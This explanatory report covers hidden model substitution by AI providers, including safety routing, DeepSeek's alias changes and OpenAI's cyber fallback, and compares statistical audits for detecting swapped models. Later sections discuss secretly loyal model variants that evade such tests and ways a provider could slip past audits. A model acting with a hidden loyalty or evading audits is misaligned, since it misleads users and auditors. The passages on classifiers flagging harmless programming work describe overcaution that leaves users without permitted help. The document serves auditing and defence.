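A refusal can come from the model, which writes it as ordinary text, or from the serving layer, which can return a code. OpenAI's API returns the code cyber_policy when it stops a request on cybersecurity grounds. The code shows which policy the safeguard applied, and the caller cannot mistake it for a normal answer. A list of codes can be incomplete, though, as Claude Fable 5's was at launch.

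The client, the program on the user's machine, may keep records that it does not display. Codex records model changes in its session files, according to Vaughan, and a browser can save everything it exchanges with a website. Users discovered ChatGPT's safety router from such records. The client's log copies what the server sent, so if the server reports the wrong model, the log will too. Some testers also inspect the client's code to see what it can do. If the code accepts a different model from the server, a switch is possible, but only a record of a real request can show that one happened.

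### Names that change their meaning

Release notes describe what a company says it changed and when. They can explain a difference that everyone sees on the same day, but not one that affects a single account. They also matter because some model names are aliases that a provider can switch from one model to another.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, served at least ten successive versions under the API name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026, according to its *Change Log* (2026). For part of that time, a second name, deepseek-reasoner, led to the same weights, configured to reason at length before answering. The table lists some of the changes.

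| Date | Name in the request | What answered |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | deepseek-chat | V3 |
| 1 December 2025 | deepseek-chat | V3.2, without extended reasoning |
| 24 April 2026 | deepseek-chat | V4 Flash, without extended reasoning |
| 31 July 2026 | deepseek-v4-flash | V4 Flash, after further training |
| 10 September 2026 | deepseek-v4-flash | V4.1 Flash, a model with a new architecture |
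| 17 October 2026 | deepseek-flash | An updated V4.1 Flash |

The July change is the hardest to notice. DeepSeek kept the model's architecture and size and repeated only the last stage of training, so the weights changed under the same name. It also updated only the API that day, so anyone comparing DeepSeek's app with its API in early August would have compared two different models, though nobody had hidden the difference. Readers can track such changes in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, which has paired each API name with a dated version. For instance, deepseek-v4-pro stood for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

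When it launched V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for its larger model, deepseek-v4-pro, to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash price until V4.1 Pro was ready. *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, contains a customer email describing the same plan. DeepSeek argued that the smaller model was now better, faster and cheaper. That may be true on average, but a company that had spent weeks checking V4 Pro on its own contracts would have had to start again, even though the model name had not changed.

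DeepSeek then changed its plan and wrote in its change log that, "in response to user demand", it would keep offering V4 Pro after 14 September on the same terms. Yotta Labs (2026), an AI infrastructure company, reports that the reversal came before the deadline. The V4 Pro name therefore still leads to V4 Pro, but DeepSeek did redirect the older V4 Flash names to V4.1 Flash.

The launch announcement still included the abandoned plan on 7 November. A tester who had read only that page would have been looking for a substitution that DeepSeek had called off. Change logs also contain mistakes. In its entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduces deepseek-reasoner as the new model R1, then in the next sentence tells developers to use the same name to reach V3. "V3" is presumably a mistake, since DeepSeek was launching R1.

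### Asking the model what it is

A tester can also ask "Which model are you?", but the reply may be wrong because a neural network has no direct access to the name of its weights file or to the router's decision. It can only produce a name that it learned in training or that appears in its context, such as in the system prompt. When OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would name the active model on request, it was in effect promising that the serving layer would give the model the right name.

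What the reply is worth depends on how much more likely the advertised model is to give that name than a substitute would be:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{name given} \mid \text{advertised model})}{P(\text{name given} \mid \text{substitute})}$$

If the advertised model gives its own name 95% of the time and a substitute without instructions gives that name 5% of the time, hearing the name multiplies the odds in favour of the advertised model by 19. But a reseller can add one line to the system prompt telling the substitute to use that name. If the substitute then also gives the name 95% of the time, *L* is 1 and the answer doesn't help the tester tell the two models apart. Asking a model its name is therefore useful only when the provider hasn't given a substitute such an instruction.

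A wrong name is weak evidence too. Text from the web includes many conversations with other companies' chatbots, so a model trained on it may give one of their names. If the router switches models in the middle of a conversation, the new model can repeat the name the old one gave. The question may also go to a different model from the one that wrote the suspicious answer, as it could with ChatGPT's safety router. It is still worth asking occasionally, in fresh conversations and always in the same words, because a sudden change in the replies suggests that something has changed, though it could be only the system prompt.

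### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first model the company launched as "High" in cybersecurity capability, a rating that requires extra safeguards. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI held back full API access at first, so customers reached the model mainly through Codex.

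OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations" while the company adjusted its classifiers. A reader could easily have taken this to mean more refusals, and nothing in it indicated that an older model might answer instead.

On 12 February, a week after the launch, a Pro subscriber posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on Hacker News. The user had worked with the model since the morning, and in the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and felt very different. So the user turned on Codex's detailed logging, which at 20:41 UTC recorded a completed response with "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in its model field.

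The slowness alone would have been poor evidence of a switch to the old model, since the new one could be slow too. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another customer found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day traffic was to blame. The log line is much better evidence because it gives the model name and version date that OpenAI's servers attached to one particular response, and OpenAI had nothing to gain by putting an older model's name there. The log could not show why the switch happened or how many people it affected.

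OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, explains that automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. The page and the user's log name the same model, which makes both more credible. OpenAI expected the rule to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. Users who thought they had been wrongly flagged could report it, and those who verified their identity could get GPT-5.3-Codex back.

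OpenAI introduced the notices after the rule. When it wrote the page, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program notified users when another model was answering, and the company promised notices in its other clients "in the next few days". Until then, many of the people affected could have found out only as the Hacker News user did. One commenter at the time said that a bug had also led OpenAI's system to flag some people for cyber abuse, and believed that the company had since fixed it.

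OpenAI first applied many of these checks to whole accounts. According to Vaughan, after repeated flags the older model could end up answering everything the user sent, however harmless, until the user passed verification or the penalty lapsed. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. In August, however, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) listed six complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub from users describing much the same pattern. They said that a flag raised in one session carried over into unrelated ones, and that logging out did not clear it. Some users could not pass the identity check that was supposed to lift the restriction. A reply in the Hacker News thread reported that the problem had returned after verification. OpenAI tells users that the thumbs-down button helps to improve its systems but does not immediately remove a check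 on an account.

Users blame ordinary programming words such as "token", "sync" and "scan". Vaughan notes that in April 2026 a user reported being flagged while tidying up the interface of their own program. These reports are good evidence that false positives happen but, like the sabotage complaints about Claude, poor evidence of how often. The list of trigger words is also guesswork, because nobody in these reports seems to have sent the same request a few dozen times with and without a word such as "token" from a clean account.

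Vaughan suggests sending Codex a trivial command and reading the model field in the reply. This test works if the whole account is under a penalty, because even a trivial command will go to GPT-5.2. If the classifier judges each request separately, the trivial command will reach the advertised model, and the tester will wrongly conclude that no requests are being rerouted. To detect rerouting in that case, she has to read the field on every response in the session that worried her.

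OpenAI treats developers who call the API differently. According to its warning, quoted in the forum thread, it could temporarily suspend their access to GPT-5.3-Codex over suspicious traffic and return the error code cyber_policy instead of an answer. In late November 2026, OpenAI still had much the same rule for its newer cyber models. After warnings and human review, it may suspend only the user concerned if the developer labels each end user with an identifier; otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. For customers whose data it does not keep, OpenAI can also stop individual requests, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived.

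The same security question could therefore get a weaker answer in Codex and an error through the API. The error is more disruptive, but the developer knows immediately what has happened. An auditor who tested only the API would have found no substitution and could easily have assumed that Codex users were getting the model they had chosen.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 mini

A less settled case began in August 2026, when paying ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol complained on OpenAI's developer forum that a much smaller model was answering. The most precise report in the thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, describes a request sent at 13:27 GMT on 23 August. The user had asked for the thinking version with extended effort, but the server's response listed gpt-5-5-mini as the model finally chosen. ChatGPT showed no notice about a usage limit or a fallback. The user gave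 OpenAI's support team the request ID, screenshots and a saved copy of the browser's network traffic, so OpenAI could check the claim. By 26 August the problem had gone away.

Other reports in the thread are harder to interpret. One subscriber had the smaller model for about four days before a banner appeared: "It looks like someone else may be using your ChatGPT account." The banner promised access to "all features" once the account was secure but apparently did not mention a change of model. The user denied sharing the account but had been using a VPN, which hides a computer's location. Another participant guessed that OpenAI was cracking down on shared accounts or on people who buy subscriptions through countries where they are cheaper.

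Apparently the same subscriber then opened a new account with a new subscription and still got an instant answer to a hard astrophysics problem, with no sign of reasoning. The report included no server data. An instant answer suggests that the model did not reason, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off would look much the same.

A usage limit is the most innocent explanation. Vaughan described a mini model taking over after 160 messages, without notice. But the first user was still seeing the problem on 26 August, more than two and a half days after the recorded request. A three-hour allowance would explain that only if the user kept running out, while a longer allowance could explain it more easily. A security restriction fits the banner well, but OpenAI would then have had to restrict the subscriber's new account too. It would also explain why some people saw no banner, if OpenAI applied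 the restriction first and added the message later, as it had done with Codex.

A fault is also plausible. According to one reply in the thread, "the team" had deployed a fix that helped some of those affected and was still looking into the rest. Companies don't usually fix rules that work as intended, but the reply gave no cause, and the fix may only have narrowed a security check that was flagging the wrong people.

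The server data make it likely that at least one paying customer asked for one model and got another without notice. It is still unclear whether all the complaints had the same cause, how many people were affected, and whether OpenAI meant to restrict them. Testers who open several accounts and use a VPN to appear in different countries look a lot like the account sharers the banner was aimed at, so they could trigger a restriction that ordinary users never encounter.

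### What fuller labels would give away

Most of these disputes would be short if every response included the exact model name and the reason for choosing it. But a router chooses a model by reading the request, so a record of its choices also contains information about what people asked. Chen measured how much, using about 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations.

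Chen ran the requests through openly available routers. One of them, RouteLLM, sends each request either to a strong, expensive model or to a weak, cheap one. Chen set it to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model, then compared sensitive requests with ordinary ones of similar length, because logs often show length anyway. Requests about harassment or self-harm reached the strong model 19 percentage points less often than comparable ordinary requests. Medical requests reached it 31 points less often, and sexual requests 10 points more often. A second router sent all four kinds to the strong model less often than comparable ordinary requests, though the gap for self-harm could have been chance once Chen removed repeated prompts.

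A single choice gives away little. RouteLLM sent about 19% of medical requests to the strong model, against 50% of ordinary ones. If 5% of an office's requests are medical, seeing that the weak model answered raises the chance that a particular request was medical to only about 8%:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.81}{0.05 \times 0.81 + 0.95 \times 0.50} \approx 0.08$$

A router's repeated choices reveal more about a user than a single choice. From 20 of RouteLLM's decisions, Chen tried to distinguish people who asked medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests from people who never did. Given one person from each group, the method would identify which was which 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%, which Chen regards as an upper estimate.

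These numbers are rough. The 71% fell short of the 75% target Chen set before the study. AI systems labelled which requests were medical, and only 70% to 75% of their medical labels were correct when checked, below the required 85%. The study also used open routers, not the ones inside ChatGPT or Claude, and Chen's test of a commercial router was still unfinished in October 2026. The study supports the claim that routing records leak topics, but the size of the leak in a commercial product could be quite different.

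A user's own colleagues can often read such records. At least six of the eleven systems Chen surveyed can record who called which model without storing any text, and two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do so by default. Every member of an organisation on OpenRouter can see the model, cost and timing of the other members' requests. An employer could turn off conversation logging, tell the staff so, and still use these records to try to work out who keeps asking about their health.

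Safety rules leak the topic more directly, because the model's name indicates it. Anyone who sees "gpt-5-chat-safety" logged next to an employee's name at 2 a.m. can reasonably guess what the conversation was about. Chen's best defence was to adjust the router so that each sensitive category reached the strong model as often as other requests of the same length. This lowered accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.2 points. But it depends on labelling topics accurately, and it can't help with a safety fallback, which exists to treat some topics differently.

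A provider could limit the harm by showing the full model name and the reason only to the person who sent the request, and putting less detail in any log that others can read. An auditor would then need users to hand over their own records, as the people in the Codex and Sol threads did.

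## Testing an endpoint against a known model

A provider can label an endpoint with any model name, but models differ in how they write, so the answers can help identify which model wrote them. A tester who can run the advertised model, or who trusts someone else's copy of it, can collect answers from that model and the endpoint and check whether they could have come from the same model. Researchers developed most of these tests to catch resellers and hosting companies that save money by quietly using a cheaper model. The tests could also reveal a variant that serves interests other than the user's, if its answers to the test questions differ enough from the advertised model's.

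### The question in statistical terms

A chatbot usually picks each word at random from a weighted list, so it can answer the same question differently every time. One answer proves little, and the tester has to compare *distributions*, meaning all the answers a model might give, together with their probabilities. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model answers prompt *x* with the text *y*, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the endpoint. The tester then has two hypotheses:

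$$H_0:\ Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\ \text{for every test prompt } x$$

$$H_1:\ Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)\ \text{for at least some } x$$

H₀ is the *null hypothesis* that the endpoint answers exactly as the reference model does. The tester works out how surprising her samples would be if H₀ were true, and rejects H₀ if they would be very surprising. The *false positive rate* is the chance that she rejects H₀ for an endpoint that matches the reference model. She sets this rate in advance, usually at 5%. *Power* is the chance that she rejects H₀ for an endpoint that differs. It depends on the size of the difference and the number of answers she collects.

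A test result means little without the test's power and false positive rate. A test with 20% power misses four out of five real differences, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the endpoint serves the known model. A single rejection can also mislead, since a tester who runs a test with a 5% false positive rate every week will wrongly flag a matching endpoint two or three times a year on average.

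### Comparing whole answers

The starting point for most later work is the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, which needs only the text of the answers. It has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles, and have the reference model and the endpoint each continue them about ten times per prompt.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt, compare them position by position, and count the positions where they have the same token.
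3. Average this count over pairs of reference answers (*S*ᵣ), pairs of endpoint answers (*S*ₑ) and mixed pairs (*S*ₘ).
4. Calculate the distance *D* = *S*ᵣ + *S*ₑ − 2*S*ₘ.
5. Find out how large *D* becomes by chance, either by drawing more reference samples or by repeatedly shuffling all the answers into two random groups. Reject the null hypothesis if the real *D* is larger than 95% of these values.

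Suppose the reference model's two answers to a prompt are "the red house" and "the red barn", and the endpoint's are "a small house" and "a small barn". The two reference answers share two words, and so do the endpoint's. The four pairs that combine a reference answer with an endpoint answer share 0.5 words on average, so *D* is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the endpoint were running the reference model, these mixed pairs would be about as similar as pairs from the same source, and *D* would be close to zero.

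The measure checks each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words combine. A model that outputs "safe mine" half the time and "risky dam" the other half would get the same score as one that splits evenly between "risky mine" and "safe dam". Gao and colleagues chose the measure anyway because it detected common changes with few samples.

The researchers first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. Some were *quantised* versions of a model, in which the provider stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others contained a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten answers per prompt. It also detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass over 1,000 examples. Training on computer code changed the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles enough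 for the test to detect. Swapping in a different model was easiest to detect, with 100% power except between members of the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers that offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. They accepted weights stored as either 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions, which 11 did. The false positive rate was 1%, so chance is unlikely to explain this result. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed them all. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses. At the time, only two of the nine providers had told customers about changes that could affect the answers.

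Each audit cost less than a dollar, so anyone with a copy of the weights can check whether an endpoint uses them for every request. A provider that changes only some of the answers is much harder to catch.

### Why partial routing is hard to see

Let *f* be the routing fraction and R the distribution of the other variant's answers. If the router picks requests at random, the endpoint's distribution is a mixture:

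$$Q = (1-f)\,P + f\,R \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q - P = f\,(R - P)$$

At a routing fraction of 10%, every difference between the two variants shrinks to a tenth, and *D* shrinks to a hundredth because it is a squared distance.

A yes/no probe shows what this does to the cost of a test. Suppose the tester has a question that the advertised model answers "yes" 50% of the time and the other variant 70% of the time. She asks the endpoint and the reference model *n* times each and compares the two shares of "yes". To find a difference between shares *p*₀ and *p*₁ with a false positive rate of 5% and 80% power, she needs roughly

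$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

answers from each side. The number 1.96 comes from the false positive rate and 0.84 from the power. At a routing fraction of *f*, the endpoint's share of "yes" is 50% plus *f* times 20 points.

| Routing fraction | Endpoint's share of "yes" | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
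| 25% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 10% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 5% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 1% | 50.2% | 981,000 |

The required sample grows roughly as 1/*f*² because the random error in a measured share falls only with the square root of the number of answers. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many answers. If the tester can run the reference model herself, she can draw as many reference answers as she likes, which roughly halves the number she needs from the endpoint. At 10%, she would still need about 4,900.

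The formula also assumes that the router chooses a model separately for each request. With sticky routing, the tester has to open a new conversation each time. If the router chooses by account, more questions from the same account won't help.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, replaced some answers from the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with answers from an 8-bit version of the same model, then ran the test by Gao and colleagues. When only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an endpoint with no substitutions. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

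This looks worse than the 77.4% median that Gao and colleagues reported, but theirs included harsher changes, such as watermarks and 4-bit weights. Storing weights in 8 bits changes a model's answers very little, and other methods also fail to detect it. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version, and the classifiers told the original from the 8-bit version with about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Benchmarks didn't reliably separate the versions either. One 8-bit Llama model scored 77.8% on a general knowledge exam, against 78.2% for the original, and scored higher than the original on a set of graduate-level science questions.

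### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A tester who has the reference model's weights can both sample from it and calculate how likely it is to produce each answer the endpoint returns. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use these likelihoods to learn more from each request.

The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the endpoint once. She also runs each prompt 100 times through the reference model on her own machine. She then scores all 101 answers to a prompt by how far down the reference model's list of likely next words each word was, so answers with more unlikely words score higher. For each prompt, she records where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers.

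If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 fall in the top tenth, the endpoint's answers are more unusual than the reference model's tend to be. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

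To allow for partial routing, Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of their rank test over routing fractions from zero to 100%. For 4-bit versions of three small open models, this average was 39% to 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for the test by Gao and colleagues with the same number of requests. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test's average was about 5%, which is no better than chance. It detected hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules much more easily, with an average power of 86% to 90%.

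The test also sends the endpoint each question only once and uses ordinary conversation, which makes the audit harder for a provider to detect than one that repeats the same 25 prompts. But Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knew the method, and it works only for models with public weights.

### Random numbers as a fingerprint

Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and their biases differ. When prompted for a random number from 1 to 100, one model may return 42 far too often, while another returns 73 more often. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a test based on these biases that also estimates the routing fraction.

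The tester first collects random numbers and strings from a trusted source of the advertised model and from models she thinks a provider might substitute for it. She trains a classifier on 179 measurements of each answer, such as how often each symbol appears and how many times in a row it repeats. The classifier scores how untypical a new answer is of the advertised model. She sets a threshold that the advertised model rarely exceeds, and an answer that scores above it is a *tell*. IRIS uses the collected answers to calculate how many requests the audit will need before the tester contacts the suspect endpoint.

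Tells can beat the 1/*f*² rule. Suppose the advertised model almost never answers 87, while the other variant does so half the time. At a routing fraction of 10%, each request has a 5% chance of producing an 87. To see at least one with a probability of 80%, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.2)}{0.10 \times 0.5} \approx 33$$

requests instead of 9,800. Halving the routing fraction now only doubles the sample. But the advertised model really must avoid 87. To keep the false positive rate for 33 requests at 5%, it may answer 87 no more than about once in 660 times, and the tester needs some 2,000 reference answers without an 87 to be confident of that.

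Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Among 17 commercial and open models, the median pair needed about 64 requests at a routing fraction of 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. With that many requests, a mixed batch usually looks more suspicious than an honest one, which is an easier standard to meet than passing a test with a fixed false positive rate. Their practical version of the audit, designed to avoid false alarms, still followed the 1/*f*² rule. With 80 requests and a routing fraction of 30%, it had an average power of 85% and flagged 1.7% of honest endpoints. The average power excludes 54 of the 272 possible pairs that were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related.

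The estimate of the routing fraction is simple. If *a* is the advertised model's rate of tells, *q* the substitute's and *t* the endpoint's, then

$$\hat f = \frac{t - a}{q - a}$$

In a hypothetical example, the advertised model gives telltale answers 2% of the time, the substitute 60% and the endpoint 13.6%. The estimated share of requests going to the substitute is then (13.6 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2), or 20%. If the tester doesn't know which substitute the provider is using, she can assume that all its answers are telltale, which gives a lower bound of about 12%. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the estimate was off by about 4 percentage points on average when the substitute was one of the models they had sampled.

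A model's choice of random numbers reveals little about the rest of its behaviour, so this test is weak at finding a secret loyalty. A variant with different weights may pick different numbers and be easy to catch, but one with the same weights and a hidden instruction about a copper mine would probably pick numbers much as the original does.

### Honest differences that trip a test

The null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference model have the same distribution, but two honest providers of the same weights seldom have identical distributions. One reason is that their sampling settings can differ. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the model prefers its most likely words. If a model picks among three possible next words with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, the probabilities at temperature 0.5 are about 78%, 20% and 2%. A tester who assumes the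 wrong temperature will therefore see a large difference between two copies of the same model.

A default system prompt can also change the length, tone and content of every answer. Some providers apply penalties that discourage repeated words. Quantisation is harder to classify, because a provider may regard 8-bit weights as an ordinary engineering choice while a customer who paid for the full model may not.

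Hardware and software have smaller effects. A graphics chip rounds its calculations, and the rounding depends on the chip, the software and the other requests in the same batch. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers with the randomness turned off, so the model should always choose its most likely word. The answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. Some APIs also return the probability of each word, which would make differences between models much easier to detect, but the probabilities shifted between two types of chip and between versions of the same software.

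Zhu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test rejected a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face every time. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text by one character and spoiled the position-by-position comparison. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

One solution is to widen the null hypothesis. The tester lists all the configurations that an honest provider might use and rejects the null hypothesis only if the endpoint differs from every one of them. Gao and colleagues did this with two configurations. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 to 19, which vary in temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision. With so many honest configurations, a simple test has to tolerate large differences. When Mei, Tian and colleagues calibrated the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues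 to this wider null hypothesis, both had zero power to detect a routing fraction of 10% with 200 requests.

Their own method relies on the fact that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while partial routing adds a few answers that stand out. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts once each and has a local copy of the advertised model read every answer. For each word she calculates how surprising it was, *s*, how surprising the model's words would be on average at that point, *H*, and the variance, *σ*². The score for an answer at temperature *T* is

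$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

An answer that the model could easily have written scores near zero. The tester then chooses the temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shared shift. She counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more of them than legitimate configurations usually produce.

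If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, a batch of 200 honest answers would usually contain none above 3, but Mei and colleagues had to allow between five and eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The allowance has to cover penalties in particular, because when they left penalties out of the list of honest configurations, their test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

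Mei and colleagues have the best results so far for detecting partial routing on real services. Their test flagged each of 26 honest endpoints for two open models in at most 6.9% of audits. When 10% of requests went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. At 5%, it could often still detect a substitute from a different model family. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

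The test can still miss a substitute closely related to the advertised model. When the substitute was the model's previous release, running on its developer's own platform, and the answers were long, the test's power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a routing fraction of 25%. The test detected the same release much more easily when another company served it, so detection depends on the substitute's settings as well as its weights. Mei and colleagues work at TokenRhythm Technologies and adapted the competing tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

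Widening the null hypothesis can also make a secret loyalty harder to detect, because a provider could deliver one through a system prompt, and the list of honest configurations includes a system prompt. The test did flag an endpoint that adds its own documented system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. But that prompt apparently affected ordinary answers, and a loyalty to one mining firm might not.

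### When there is no reference model

These methods work best for open models such as Llama and Qwen. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so outsiders cannot run their own copy, draw unlimited answers from it or calculate how likely it was to write a given sentence. The rank test and API-TAIL therefore cannot be used on these models. IRIS and the test by Gao and colleagues need only text, but the text must come from a source the tester trusts.

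If she is checking a reseller, the developer's own API can be that source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) does this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. It compares three of them with the official APIs on mathematics, science and safety questions. At one service, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official ones. Zhang and colleagues cite two other results from the study: about 45.8% of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and one endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The study also warns that passing the equality test does not prove that an endpoint serves the model it claims to, since the test covers only the answers it compared.

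When a tester suspects the developer itself, the developer's API is no longer an independent reference. The API's answers may also differ from the app's simply because the two are configured differently. A tester can save answers and compare them with later ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but a difference shows only that something has changed, and companies often change their models. The remaining option is to compare the answers that different accounts receive.

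*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) works around the missing reference by finding which of many known models an endpoint most resembles, rather than testing whether it matches one. It is designed for services that hide their model behind an unknown system prompt. An AI assistant writes questions that fit the service, such as a request for a shopping chatbot to compare two products. The candidate models answer the same questions, continue the service's own answers and respond to follow-up questions about them. The method then selects the closest match.

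With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. The right model was among its top five matches 92.1% of the time. These results are good for identifying an unknown model but weak grounds for accusing a provider, because a tester who flagged every endpoint whose closest match was not the advertised model would wrongly accuse about one honest provider in five. Li and colleagues also assume that the same model answers throughout the test, so their method isn't suited to partial routing.

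Another approach uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some products show next to the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system in which an auditor puts a different watermark in each model's summaries. The auditor uses a secret key to pick about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, then trains an adapter that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. To test a product that claims to use model A, the auditor counts how many of model A's words appear in a published summary. If they don't appear unusually often, another model probably wrote it.

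In tests on four small open models, with false positives held at 1%, SUMMARK caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced the detection rate to 79%. A different model trained to imitate the watermark fooled the auditor in up to 63% of cases.

The provider has to agree to use the adapters, so an outsider cannot run this test alone. The test also checks only the summary, so a provider could have the advertised model write the summary and a different model write the answer, which is what would mislead the tax inspector.

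| Method | What the tester needs | Requests to the endpoint | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Trusted answers to the same prompts | About 250 | 77% median power when every answer comes from the changed model |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | The weights | 100 | 39% to 64% average power against 4-bit versions, across all routing fractions |
| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | Trusted answers, plus samples from likely substitutes | 80 | 85% average power at a routing fraction of 30%, for models that are not too similar |
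| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | The weights | 200 | At least 69% power at a routing fraction of 10% in 13 of 16 cases |
| AdaptPrint (Li and colleagues) | A set of known models to compare | A short conversation | Names the right model out of 27 in 80.6% of cases |
| SUMMARK | The provider's participation | One summary | Catches 97.5% to 100% of substitutions among small models |

### What a rejection shows

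Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the endpoint's answers to the tested prompts follow a different distribution from the reference model's. It doesn't show the cause, whether the provider intended the difference, or whether it harms anyone. Zhang and colleagues compared one open model across several providers on OpenRouter and found that the answers differed in 14 of 15 pairs of providers. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level software.

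The size of the difference between an endpoint and the original model doesn't reliably show how much its accuracy has changed. Gao and colleagues measured how far each provider's Llama endpoint was from the original and compared that distance with the change in its score on programming tasks. The two were only moderately related, and distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy. Some endpoints were far from the original but scored about the same, often because the endpoint and the original both failed nearly every task in different ways.

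If the test finds a difference, the tester should first rule out innocent explanations. She can set the temperature explicitly, look for documented system prompts, restore stray spaces and repeat the test on another day. If the difference persists, IRIS or AdaptPrint may identify the model that is answering. A cheaper relative of the advertised model suggests that the provider is saving money. If the closest match is still the advertised model, its configuration may have changed, and she has to read the answers to see how.

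An endpoint that passes the test may still differ from the known model on prompts the tester didn't choose. Gao and colleagues found more deviations with programming and instruction prompts than with Wikipedia text. A secret loyalty may affect a much narrower range of prompts. Further training on code was detectable in Wikipedia continuations, but Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models wrote almost exactly like the originals in ordinary conversations.

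A narrow loyalty dilutes the evidence just as partial routing does. Suppose the tester pools answers to yes/no questions on 50 topics, and the variant leans 20 points towards "yes" on only one of them, the mine. The overall difference is then 0.4 points, and she needs about 245,000 answers from each side, even if every request reaches the loyal variant. If she tests each topic separately, she has to lower the false positive rate to 0.1% per topic to keep the overall rate at 5%. She then needs about 200 answers per topic from each side, or roughly 10,000 per side in all. If she already suspects the mine and asks only about it, 91 answers from each side are enough.

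## Comparing the answers different accounts receive

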